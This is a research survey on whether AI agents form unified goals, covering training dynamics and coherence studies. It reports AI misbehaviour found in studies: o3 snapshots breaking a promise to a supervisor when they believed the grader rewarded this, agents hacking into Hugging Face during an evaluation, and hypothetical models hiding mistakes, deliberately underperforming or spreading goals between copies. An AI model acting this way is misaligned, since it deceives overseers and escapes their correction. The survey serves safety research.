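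Jeremy Gillen's *Context-dependent consequentialism* concerns an intermediate case, an agent that chooses actions for their consequences only in some contexts. A simple example is the robot that plans only when its camera detects blue, which would fail at any task that took it through a white corridor. To finish a long task, an agent needs its gate, the condition that turns planning on, to stay open throughout. The gate therefore has to respond to something that doesn't change, such as the task's instructions. Agents that succeed at long tasks should then tend to have wider gates, each covering a whole task. Such an agent could spend one year getting a factory built and the next reducing a hospital's waiting times, with no aim that explains both.

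The distinction between one task and all tasks matters less as tasks get longer. If a company tells an AI to keep it profitable indefinitely, that task may cover everything the AI does. It would then behave much like an agent with a single goal, at least until someone gave it a different task.

### What a competent agent must know

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that can do many different tasks must also know a lot about its world. Roughly, if an agent comes close to the best possible performance on a wide enough range of goals, one can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its actions alone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this theorem.

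The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A goal is either a sequence of conditions, such as reaching a door, pushing it and finding it open, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of conditions in the longest sequence. The agent receives the goal as an input, and for every goal of depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

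In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 35% of pushes, and an experimenter wants to learn this percentage by watching the robot. The experimenter tells the robot to press either a red or a blue button and then push the door 20 times. The robot achieves its goal if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to press the button for the more likely result.

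When k is 6, the red button gives a 42% chance of success and the blue button 58%, so the robot presses blue. When k is 7, the chances are 60% and 40%, so it presses red. The experimenter can infer from the switch that the door opens about six or seven times in 20. Doing the same for every state and action gives a map of the whole environment. In the original theorem, which is for agents that don't choose at random, the error of each estimated probability is at most

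√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001, the estimate for the door will be within about 2.2 percentage points of the truth.

Cifuentes shows that this result also holds for agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. An agent that only had to be half as good as the best could choose between the buttons by flipping a coin, which would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent can't observe the full state of its environment. Cifuentes also proves that for agents that don't act at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals at which the agent has to be competent.

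None of this implies that the agent has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies the goal each time. The same robot will try for at most six openings or for more than six, depending on what it is told. An agent with a strong goal of its own might fail to meet the theorem's conditions, because it would do badly at requests that conflicted with that goal.

The theorem also doesn't specify how a network stores what it knows, so the knowledge could be spread across many separate heuristics. In Cifuentes's proof of the version with limited observation, the policy moves at random after its first choice, so its model of the world amounts to knowing which bet has better odds. Still, an agent with several motives could use a model of the world to predict what it will do in other contexts, and the predicted behavior might conflict with one of those motives.

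### The dispute about wrapper-minds

Many discussions of AI risk assume that an AI has what nostalgebraist calls a wrapper, a fixed final goal that sits outside all of the AI's abilities and determines when it uses each one. Nothing inside the wrapper can change the goal. People later called agents with this structure wrapper-minds. According to nostalgebraist, wrapper-minds are inevitably hard to align, while an AI without a wrapper might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, as people are.

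A wrapper-mind would try to keep its goal. A reply to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* compares it to Gandhi, who does not want anyone killed and so would refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer. But nostalgebraist had already pointed out that this explains why an existing wrapper-mind would last, but not how one would form. Humans became far more capable than other apes without being wrapper-minds, and they often welcome changes in their goals.

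DragonGod, another pseudonymous writer, went further in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), suggesting that strongly coherent minds may be "anti-natural". DragonGod defines an agent as strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. No known animal fits this description. Evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, but they value play, friendship and love for their own sake. DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether longer training or larger size makes systems more coherent.

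Thane Ruthenis has defended the idea of wrapper-minds, though he does not claim that every intelligent mind would become one. He argues that sufficiently varied training would favour a single general motive, so his argument depends on selection by training rather than on what an agent would choose for itself.

Animals provide good evidence about what selection produces, but weaker evidence about the effects of reflection. They can't inspect or rewrite the mechanisms behind their motives, while an AI that helps to develop its successors might be able to. Critics of DragonGod's view expect such an AI to examine its contextual influences and combine them into something like a utility function, so as to get more of what it wants. But those influences don't form a single set of wants that the change could serve, so the change would have to benefit at least one of the existing influences.

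### A bargain between motives

In a reply to nostalgebraist, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that each stage of an unstable agent would like its goals to be stable, although the stages disagree about which goals to keep. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf with very different goals at every full moon. Once human-Alice is powerful enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Alternatively, the two could agree to become one agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Both might prefer this to a future in which one keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off.

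A household robot with two motives shows how a bargain could work. In the kitchen it wants to clean, and in the living room it wants to keep people company. It has two options in each room:

| Room | Option | Cleaning | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Clean alone | 3 | 0 |
| Kitchen | Clean with someone's help | 2 | 2 |
| Living room | Just chat | 0 | 3 |
| Living room | Chat while folding laundry | 2 | 2 |

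If whichever motive is active does as it likes, the robot cleans alone and then just chats, for a total of 3 units of cleaning and 3 of company. If it chooses the compromise in both rooms, it gets 4 of each. Always maximizing cleaning plus company would lead it to choose both compromises. Quintin Pope, the co-originator of shard theory, argued in reply to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* that sufficiently rational parts of a mind should reach agreements of this kind, and that the whole would then act as though it had a utility function. With two motives, that function would have the form

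U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ stay the same in every context.

Shared weights would have to satisfy each motive at least as well as having no shared weights. If cleaning had a weight of 0.8 and company 0.2, the robot would clean alone in the kitchen and fold laundry in the living room, for 5 units of cleaning and 2 of company. The robot gets 3 units of company without shared weights, so these weights would leave the motive for company less satisfied.

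The bargain also works only if the motive for cleaning applies to laundry in the living room. If it applies only to cleaning in the kitchen, the deal gives it 2 units instead of 3, so it has no reason to accept. In the behavioral selection model's terms, context-dependent motivations have much less to offer each other in a bargain than sparse ones do.

Even a deal that serves both motives needs enforcement. Once the robot has cleaned the kitchen with someone's help, leaving the laundry would serve its motive for company better, at 3 units instead of 2. The robot would need something that stayed active in both rooms, such as a habit of keeping agreements.

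The resulting agent has a single utility function but still values two things, so an agent can become coherent without caring about only one outcome. Turner, whom DragonGod quotes in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, treats utility as a measuring stick that is useful in some situations because it helps shards for dogs and for diamonds agree on sensible plans. He doesn't think this commits a person to using one utility function in every context.

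### From many values to one principle

Reflection could also produce new values. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers who described goal misgeneralization, calls one such process "value systematization", in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one and begins to pursue that one directly. Someone who objects to stealing, lying and breaking promises might decide that all three are wrong because they harm people, and from then on judge every action by the harm it does.

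Pope describes a similar process but expects the earlier values to be harder to override. In his example, a person with ordinary moral values has to choose a charity and finds that "don't steal" and "be nice" don't help. She considers classical utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most happiness. This answers the charity question, but it also applies to stealing and killing, which her old values already cover, so she looks for cases where the two conflict. When she finds one, she can modify the new principle, limit it to questions like the charity one, or reject it. Pope suggests that this is how people arrive at versions such as rule utilitarianism, which evaluates general rules by their consequences instead of evaluating each act.

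Both accounts seem to describe real people. The outcome depends on how much an agent values a simple principle compared with its existing judgments about particular cases. An agent that gives more weight to simplicity can let a broad principle override many of the values that led to it, while one that gives more weight to its existing judgments may end up with a principle that has so many exceptions that it is hardly simpler than the values it started with.

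A language model could systematize its values without having a goal of becoming unified. Its training data includes a lot of moral philosophy, so it may have a habit of looking for a general principle when someone asks about its values, but that habit is also contextual. The model could write a persuasive essay reducing all its values to one and then hard-code test answers in its next software project. People, too, sometimes accept a theory in a philosophy seminar without changing how they live. The principle would unify the model's behaviour only if it also influenced what the model does when nobody is discussing principles.

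### When no part wants unity

A bundle made only of reflexes can't start any of these processes. A reflex for grabbing trash doesn't predict what the robot will do elsewhere, so it can't lead the robot to change that behavior. Reflection therefore won't unify such a system, however capable it becomes at its usual tasks. Training still might, and developers might do this deliberately because they want a product that behaves predictably.

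Bundles that contain planners are less stable, because a single motive may be enough to undermine the rest. Suppose one motive concerns outcomes in every context and can draw on the agent's model of the world. In pursuing it, the agent can foresee that its other habits will interfere and look for ways to weaken them. Those habits involve no foresight, so they don't lead the agent to protect them in the same way. The agent still needs a means of changing its habits. A network's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so the agent would have to work through something else that lasts, such as notes it leaves for itself.

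Redwood Research argued in 2026 that motives could shift in this way during deployment. It was mainly concerned with fitness-seekers that start with no long-term ambitions. One copy of such an AI might start to pursue an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. It might also hide a mistake, then have to hide the cover-up, until it had a lot to lose from being discovered. Reflection could also cause the shift. An AI that has always aimed for high reward may find clear evidence that no one is assigning rewards any more. It would then have to decide what to aim for instead, and both the AI and its developers may be unable to predict what it will choose.

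The ambitious goal could then spread to other copies through memory files, chat channels, shared code or further training. Redwood Research expects long-term goals to spread more easily, because an AI that wants to achieve something over many years has a reason to recruit others, while one that wants a high score on its current task does not. The goal would need to arise only once. If it arose in one of every 100,000 tasks, a company whose AIs did a million tasks a day would see it about ten times a day. As an example of a character trait spreading like a meme, Redwood Research cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

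This is speculation about future systems, as the article says, and the Grok episode shows only that a way of talking can spread. A goal in a memory file affects a copy only if the copy reads the file and tends to act on its contents. Copies with different contextual habits might follow the goal in some tasks and ignore it in others. The process could also spread several incompatible goals. But it can happen even if the original policy has no drive toward unity and its motives are never reconciled, so evidence that a model was a harmless bundle of habits at release would not settle how it will behave months later. Redwood Research therefore recommends auditing models throughout deployment and limiting the channels through which copies can communicate in ways that people can't read. It also proposes tests in which people playing the misaligned AI control only a small share of its actions and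 try to spread a bad goal to the rest.

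## Whether varied training favours one general motive

Training might make one motive dominant even in a network that never reflects on its motives. Developers train language models with reinforcement learning in many environments, or kinds of task, such as fixing a program, proving a theorem or booking a trip. A habit like skipping difficult tests earns reward in only a few of them. A tendency to work out what the grader rewards, and then do it, could earn reward in all of them, so it would be strengthened more widely than any local habit.

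A small sum shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attempt strengthens a pattern by 1 unit in the environment where it takes place and by a smaller amount, called the transfer, in every other environment. If a network trains on 50 environments in parallel and a general pattern has a transfer of 0.1, its effective learning rate in each environment is

1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

For a local habit with a transfer of 0.01, the rate is 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. In a single environment, the policy would learn the general pattern and the local habit equally fast. With 50 environments it would learn the general pattern about four times as fast as the habit, and with 500 about 8.5 times as fast. This ratio can never exceed 10, which is the ratio between the two transfers.

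The environments also have to differ from each other. If they were 50 versions of one puzzle, a habit learned on one would probably work on the other 49, so it would transfer as well as the general pattern, which would then have no advantage.

### A race between reward-seeking and habits

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, turns this argument into a mathematical model. In each attempt at a task, the network either reasons about how to get reward or relies on local skills. Each approach has some chance of success, which improves with practice. The skill gap is the difference between the two chances, and a skill's learnability is how fast practice improves it. The critical diversity is the number of environments at which reward-seeking starts to prevail over local skills.

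Let p be the share of attempts in which the network reasons about reward, r the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and h the chance of success when the network relies on habits. The log-odds of p is log(p / (1 − p)), and likewise for r and h. For a single environment, one can write rules of this kind as

rate of change in the log-odds of p = α(r − h)

rate of change in the log-odds of r = βp

rate of change in the log-odds of h = γ(1 − p)

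Reward-seeking spreads as long as it succeeds more often than habits do, and each skill improves in proportion to how often the network uses it.

Suppose the network initially reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, but in only 20% of the others, where it relies on habits. With one environment and α, β and γ all equal to 1, the habits improve quickly because they get nearly all the practice. Reward-seeking rises to just over 2% of attempts before the habits catch up, then dies out. With 50 environments and the transfers from the earlier calculation, α and β become 5.9 and γ becomes 1.49. Reward-seeking then makes up half of all attempts by the point where the habits succeed 78% of the time, and eventually makes up nearly all of them.

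The result depends heavily on the initial skill gap. If both kinds of attempt succeed 50% of the time at first, training favours the habits even with 50 environments, because they get 99% of the practice and soon succeed more often. In that case, variety makes reward-seeking disappear faster. The selection argument therefore holds only if reward-seeking starts with an advantage or improves much faster with practice. It might have an advantage where the instructions are vague but the network can see the tests that will check its work. Where the instructions say exactly what to do, thinking about the grader may add little.

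*Physics of RL* also describes simulations in which environments differed in how similar they were, how quickly the network learned in them and how good its habits were at the start. More variety still led to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments were needed for it to prevail, and the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

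Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, as the essay acknowledges. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and adds up the transfers from different environments. It also assumes that skills the network practises without thinking about reward do not help it when it does think about reward. But a network that has learned to write good code can use that skill whether or not it is thinking about reward. Changing this assumption would help reward-seeking, because it would no longer fall behind for lack of practice.

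The essay suggests testing the theoretical model on language models. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward helps by a known amount, then fine-tune the language models until such reasoning is common enough for a short training run to reinforce. They would then train on each environment separately and on groups of environments. If the argument is right, reward-seeking should need less of a head start with larger groups.

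### Traits that spread without earning reward

A pattern can also spread because it happens to accompany whatever earns the reward. Starting in 1959, the biologist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found that one equation describes both this kind of change and the changes that reinforcement learning causes in a network.

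They start with any trait that one can score in a response, such as whether it agrees with the user. Let P(x, a) be the probability of prompt x with response a before an update, and let s(x, a) be the trait score. The trait level T is the average of s over all prompts and responses. The update multiplies the probability of each pair by some factor ω(x, a), so the new trait level is the old average of ω × s. The average of ω itself is 1, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The change in the trait level is therefore the average of ω × s minus the average of ω times the average of s, which is the definition of a covariance. If the score of a given response can also change, by Δs, there is a second term:

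ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The first term is selection, and the second is transmission. Transmission is zero for any trait of the text itself, because how flattering a sentence is, for example, does not depend on which version of the network wrote it.

Suppose a model's answers are correct half of the time. It mentions the grader in 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, or 20% overall. An update then makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.02, so mentions of the grader rise to 22%, even though the reward depended only on correctness. If this happened in all 50 environments, the average rate of mentions across them would rise by 2 percentage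 points. If a habit gained as much in one environment and didn't change in the others, its average rate would rise by only 0.04 points.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by giving a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." They rewarded only correct answers but varied how often the hints were right. They trained the model for 100 updates, each with 16 new questions. They then measured how much more the model favoured a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

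Models trained with hints that were right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were none, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. The covariances, summed over the whole run, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, which probably explains why the model didn't learn to follow hints that were right 25% of the time. Copying a hint that is right half of the time gets only half of the available reward, but it is much easier to learn than arithmetic and works the same way on every question.

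The equation also worked for activity inside a network. During 20 updates on arithmetic word problems, the researchers tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity and kept the layers that produced them fixed. Features that were initially more active in correct answers generally became more common, and those more active in wrong answers became less common. Most of this change happened within about five updates, while the model's accuracy continued to improve. A trait's early association with reward therefore predicted the direction of its change fairly well, but predicted the size of the change poorly.

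The Price equation can't forecast a training run by itself, because calculating the covariance requires already knowing how an update changed the probabilities. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for changes. It also applies to every trait, so the fact that it holds is no evidence that networks develop general motives.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it against reinforcement learning runs with different training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

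The earlier transfer figures can help explain this prediction. Suppose developers can run at most 100,000 attempts in total. The table shows how much effective practice each pattern gets in a single environment, counting both the attempts made there and the transfer from other environments.

| How developers divide the attempts | General pattern (transfer 0.1) | Local habit (transfer 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
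| 10 environments, 10,000 attempts each | 19,000 | 10,900 |
| 1,000 environments, 100 attempts each | 10,090 | 1,099 |

If the same number of attempts is spread over more environments, the policy practises the general pattern roughly half as often, but the local habit only a tenth as often. Varied training can therefore favour a general motive even though the policy learns that motive more slowly.

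### Why local habits might survive

Reasoning about a grader makes answers longer, and developers often penalize long answers. *Physics of RL* leaves such penalties out. If the extra reasoning lowers reward by 0.1, reward-seeking spreads only while it succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than the habits do. Once the habits succeed 95% of the time, no strategy can beat them by that much, and training starts to favour the shorter answers. A commenter on the essay adds that knowing what a grader rewards is not enough to produce it. If the network needs local skill in every environment anyway, improving that skill may be easier than also learning to reason about reward. But the commenter also points out that one general skill could be easier to learn than a separate skill for every environment.

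Developers may also use many tasks but few kinds of reward. A thousand programming projects can all have the same kind of grader, which runs tests and counts how many pass. A model motivated to make tests pass would do as well on all of them as a model motivated to get reward. To favour the broader motive, training would also have to include tasks without tests, such as writing essays that another network grades. Even then, the model might acquire a second narrow motive for essays.

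Training can strengthen only what the network does. In the Price equation, a trait that no response shows has zero covariance with everything, including reward, so selection cannot strengthen it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this point to motives, arguing that exploration determines which ones the reward function evaluates. If a model never reasons about graders at the start, varied training has no such reasoning to select. It might instead strengthen another broad tendency the model already has, such as following instructions carefully. Geodesic's toy model leads to the same conclusion. When two patterns in it are equally good, the one that starts with more influence comes to dominate.

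A network can also route between specialists by recognizing what kind of task it has and using the habits that suit it. *Physics of RL* observes that, in the extreme case, a model could memorize a table of good actions for every training environment and never represent reward. The gated-vote model already contains a router, because each heuristic's gate determines where it applies. Routing works best when developers repeat a few clearly distinguishable environments many times. It becomes harder when every task is new, because the network then has no specialist for the task and must combine several or use something more general.

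The router may be general, since it has to work in every environment. But a mechanism that recognizes a coding task and activates coding habits has no aim of its own, so a network could become much better at handling varied tasks without acquiring a general motive.

### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that later snapshots of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader about how to write Python. They also tested more serious choices by training copies of two snapshots on documents about honesty. The documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later found that it could not finish its task without that tool.

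| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed about the grader. Training had not simply made it dishonest, because the late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty earned reward.

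The researchers had two reasons for using this indirect method. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognized a test and sided with the user because they thought the test rewarded that. And in early experiments with documents about only one authority, models often inferred that other authorities agreed with it. Putting two authorities in conflict avoids this second problem. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

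They also applied it to a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preference shifted the cheating model's choice between two ways of writing loops by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Neither way of writing a loop is a form of cheating, so a set of narrow cheating habits would not explain the increase. Training that rewarded cheating seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general, at least in coding. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, but Redwood had already judged that it had picked up cheating less thoroughly.

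These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a fairly general tendency to follow graders, but they are weaker evidence that varied training is the reason. The o3 snapshots differ in how much training they had received, and the researchers did not compare runs of equal length with different numbers of environments. The increase also varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, because a model might think about graders when it writes code but rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat.

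In December 2026 the blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but found no shift towards the grader. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to favour a general motive. Olmo may also have a less definite concept of its grader, so that documents about the grader would affect it less. Or the increase in o3 may depend on something particular to how OpenAI trained it. The result shows that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make a model measurably more reward-seeking.

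Other evidence comes from models' reasoning, actions and internal activity. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%. The difference suggests that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it, so these cases are less direct evidence than the experiments that changed what models believed.

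Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, who worked on the o3 study, goes further in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), writing that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He argues that nobody had rewarded the agents for breaking into Hugging Face during training, so they must have got the idea from pursuing a high score. This is a good argument against the explanation that the agents had learned a habit of attacking Hugging Face, but it is less decisive against a broader habit of looking for information about how a task is scored, which training could well have rewarded. An agent with that habit and enough hacking skill might do the same thing without caring about its score in any other situation.

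### Replacing habits or joining them

In the model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking replaces habits because each attempt must use one or the other. A real network can use both in the same attempt. For example, it might reason about what a grader will reward and then rely on old habits to write the code.

Even in the model, p stops changing once both kinds of attempt succeed every time, because r − h is then zero. If p has reached 60%, the network continues to rely on habits in the other 40% of attempts, however long training lasts. Old habits can also survive in environments that developers have stopped using, since few updates affect them there. Similarly, the small maze agents that Brown and Young trained in two stages remained attracted to features of their first goal after they had learned a second.

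A general motive may be confined to certain contexts. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that this has happened to grader-following. Current models tend to follow automated graders to the letter, without thinking much about the purpose of the task, but they seem to make more effort to understand what people want when a person will judge the result. The habit of following the letter may therefore apply across tasks, but only when the model detects automated grading.

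Such a boundary affects whether developers should try to reduce reward-seeking by removing information about how AI training and grading work from the text that models learn from, as one proposal suggests. Puria supports removing details of specific tests, since a model that doesn't recognize a test is less likely to look for ways to score well on it. But removing general knowledge about graders could make it harder for a model to tell automated grading from human judgment. If following instructions to the letter continued to earn high reward, the model might then learn to follow them that way everywhere, including in its work for people. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, but uses it to show how little anyone can predict about such changes.

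Researchers could also tell the hypothetical coding assistant that hard-coding no longer earns reward, to test whether reward-seeking had replaced its old habit. If the habit remained alongside reward-seeking, the assistant might stop hard-coding in most projects but continue where the cue of three failures was strongest. Researchers would need to check individual environments to see this, because an average over all of them would only show that the assistant had become somewhat more responsive to reward.

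### Whether the general motive must be about reward

The selection argument applies to anything that helps across environments, whether or not it concerns reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives arithmetic as an example. It helps in many environments and transfers well, but it is a skill rather than a motive. So part of what varied training strengthens will be knowledge and general methods, such as checking one's work, which a model can use for any purpose.

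Reward-seekers are only one kind of fitness-seeker. Redwood Research argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also find other fitness-seekers plausible, some of them at least as much, and that these pose different risks. For example, one model might want a high score, and another might want to be the version that its developers deploy. Both would try to score well in ordinary training. But if the developers announced that they distrust perfect scores and will deploy a model that scores 90%, the first model would still aim for 100%, while the second would deliberately get some answers wrong.

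A motive to do what the developers intend could also help in every environment, as long as the graders reward the intended behaviour. Suppose 5 out of 100 environments have faulty graders that reward only cheating. A model that always does what developers intend gets full reward in the other 95 and averages 95%, while a skilled reward-seeker gets 100%. In the notation of the earlier model, r − h is 0.05, so reward-seeking slowly spreads. If developers fix all five graders, the difference disappears and training favours neither motive. The outcome then depends on which motive had more influence beforehand and how fast the model can improve with each.

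Fixing the graders wouldn't remove reward-seeking that had already developed. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker may score just as well as a model with the intended motive, so adding more environments doesn't necessarily help developers remove it. Meinke gives the example of a model that notices it could hard-code some test answers but decides against it because a grader would probably catch it. Training then rewards the model for behaving as its developers intended. If it later concludes that nobody is checking, it has no reason to behave well.

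Developers can also try to change which motive is strengthened when an action is rewarded. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader. If the model then does so, the update is supposed to strengthen instruction-following rather than a desire for reward. Puria warns that the update may instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to other features of the training environments. Nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

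There is some evidence that varied training can strengthen good behaviour well beyond the situations it covers. In 2026 researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, in areas including health, science and education. They then tested the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and good behaviour. The models did better on most of these than models given the same amount of other training.

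This result doesn't show what the models' motive was. They may have come to care about honesty and fairness in general, or acquired many related habits that together covered most of the benchmarks. They might also have learned that graders reward honesty, which would produce the same high scores. Højmark and colleagues' method could help to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could train copies of such a model on documents implying that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, then test whether the copies still keep their promises. A model with a general motive to be honest should keep them, whereas the late snapshot of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time.

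## Whether behaviour becomes more coherent as models improve

If varied training, long tasks or reflection push policies towards one aim, more capable models should behave more coherently than less capable ones. Researchers have been trying to check this since 2023, but they have used "coherence" to mean several different things. The sense relevant to a bundle of heuristics is whether one stable set of aims can explain a model's choices in different situations, and most of the studies measure something narrower.

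### Ranking crows, companies and language models

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, recruited 14 scientists he knew for a survey. Some of them compiled a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis. He explained coherence to the raters with three questions: how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess" that undermines itself.

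The raters tended to judge smarter entities less coherent within each group: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent, and that fears of a superintelligent AI relentlessly pursuing one wrong goal rest on an untested assumption.

He called the survey a pilot, and it has obvious weaknesses. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. They may also have mistaken complicated plans for confusion. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its reasons. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM's critique of later work on the same idea, adds that the three questions are about different things. A thermostat is easier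 than Google to describe with one utility function because its goal is simpler, but that doesn't mean Google works against itself.

An agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested thinking of an agent's effective ability as its total ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If total ability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 90% to 50%, effective ability rises from 9 to 50.

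### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and most of the work took place in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, with both sums taken over all the questions:

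Error incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. One can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, and define the error as the squared distance from the correct answer's list. The table shows the results for three models that choose only A or B.

| How often the model picks A | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
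|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% of the time | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model has the highest error incoherence, because its few mistakes depart from what it usually does. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of this calculation, but squared distances gave similar results.

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which were then recent. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions such as whether the model would resist being shut down. The models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. For the software repairs, the researchers compared which tests each attempt passed with the ideal of passing them all.

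Their firmest result is that errors were more incoherent on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more incoherent in attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question than in attempts with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. In software repairs, errors were also more incoherent when the model took more actions.

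Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average over several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

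On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error incoherence tended to rise with size, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. They interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

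Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at difficult tasks, the failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. However, if developers reward the wrong thing, better models may pursue it more consistently, so bias could come to account for most of their errors.

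### Other explanations for the results

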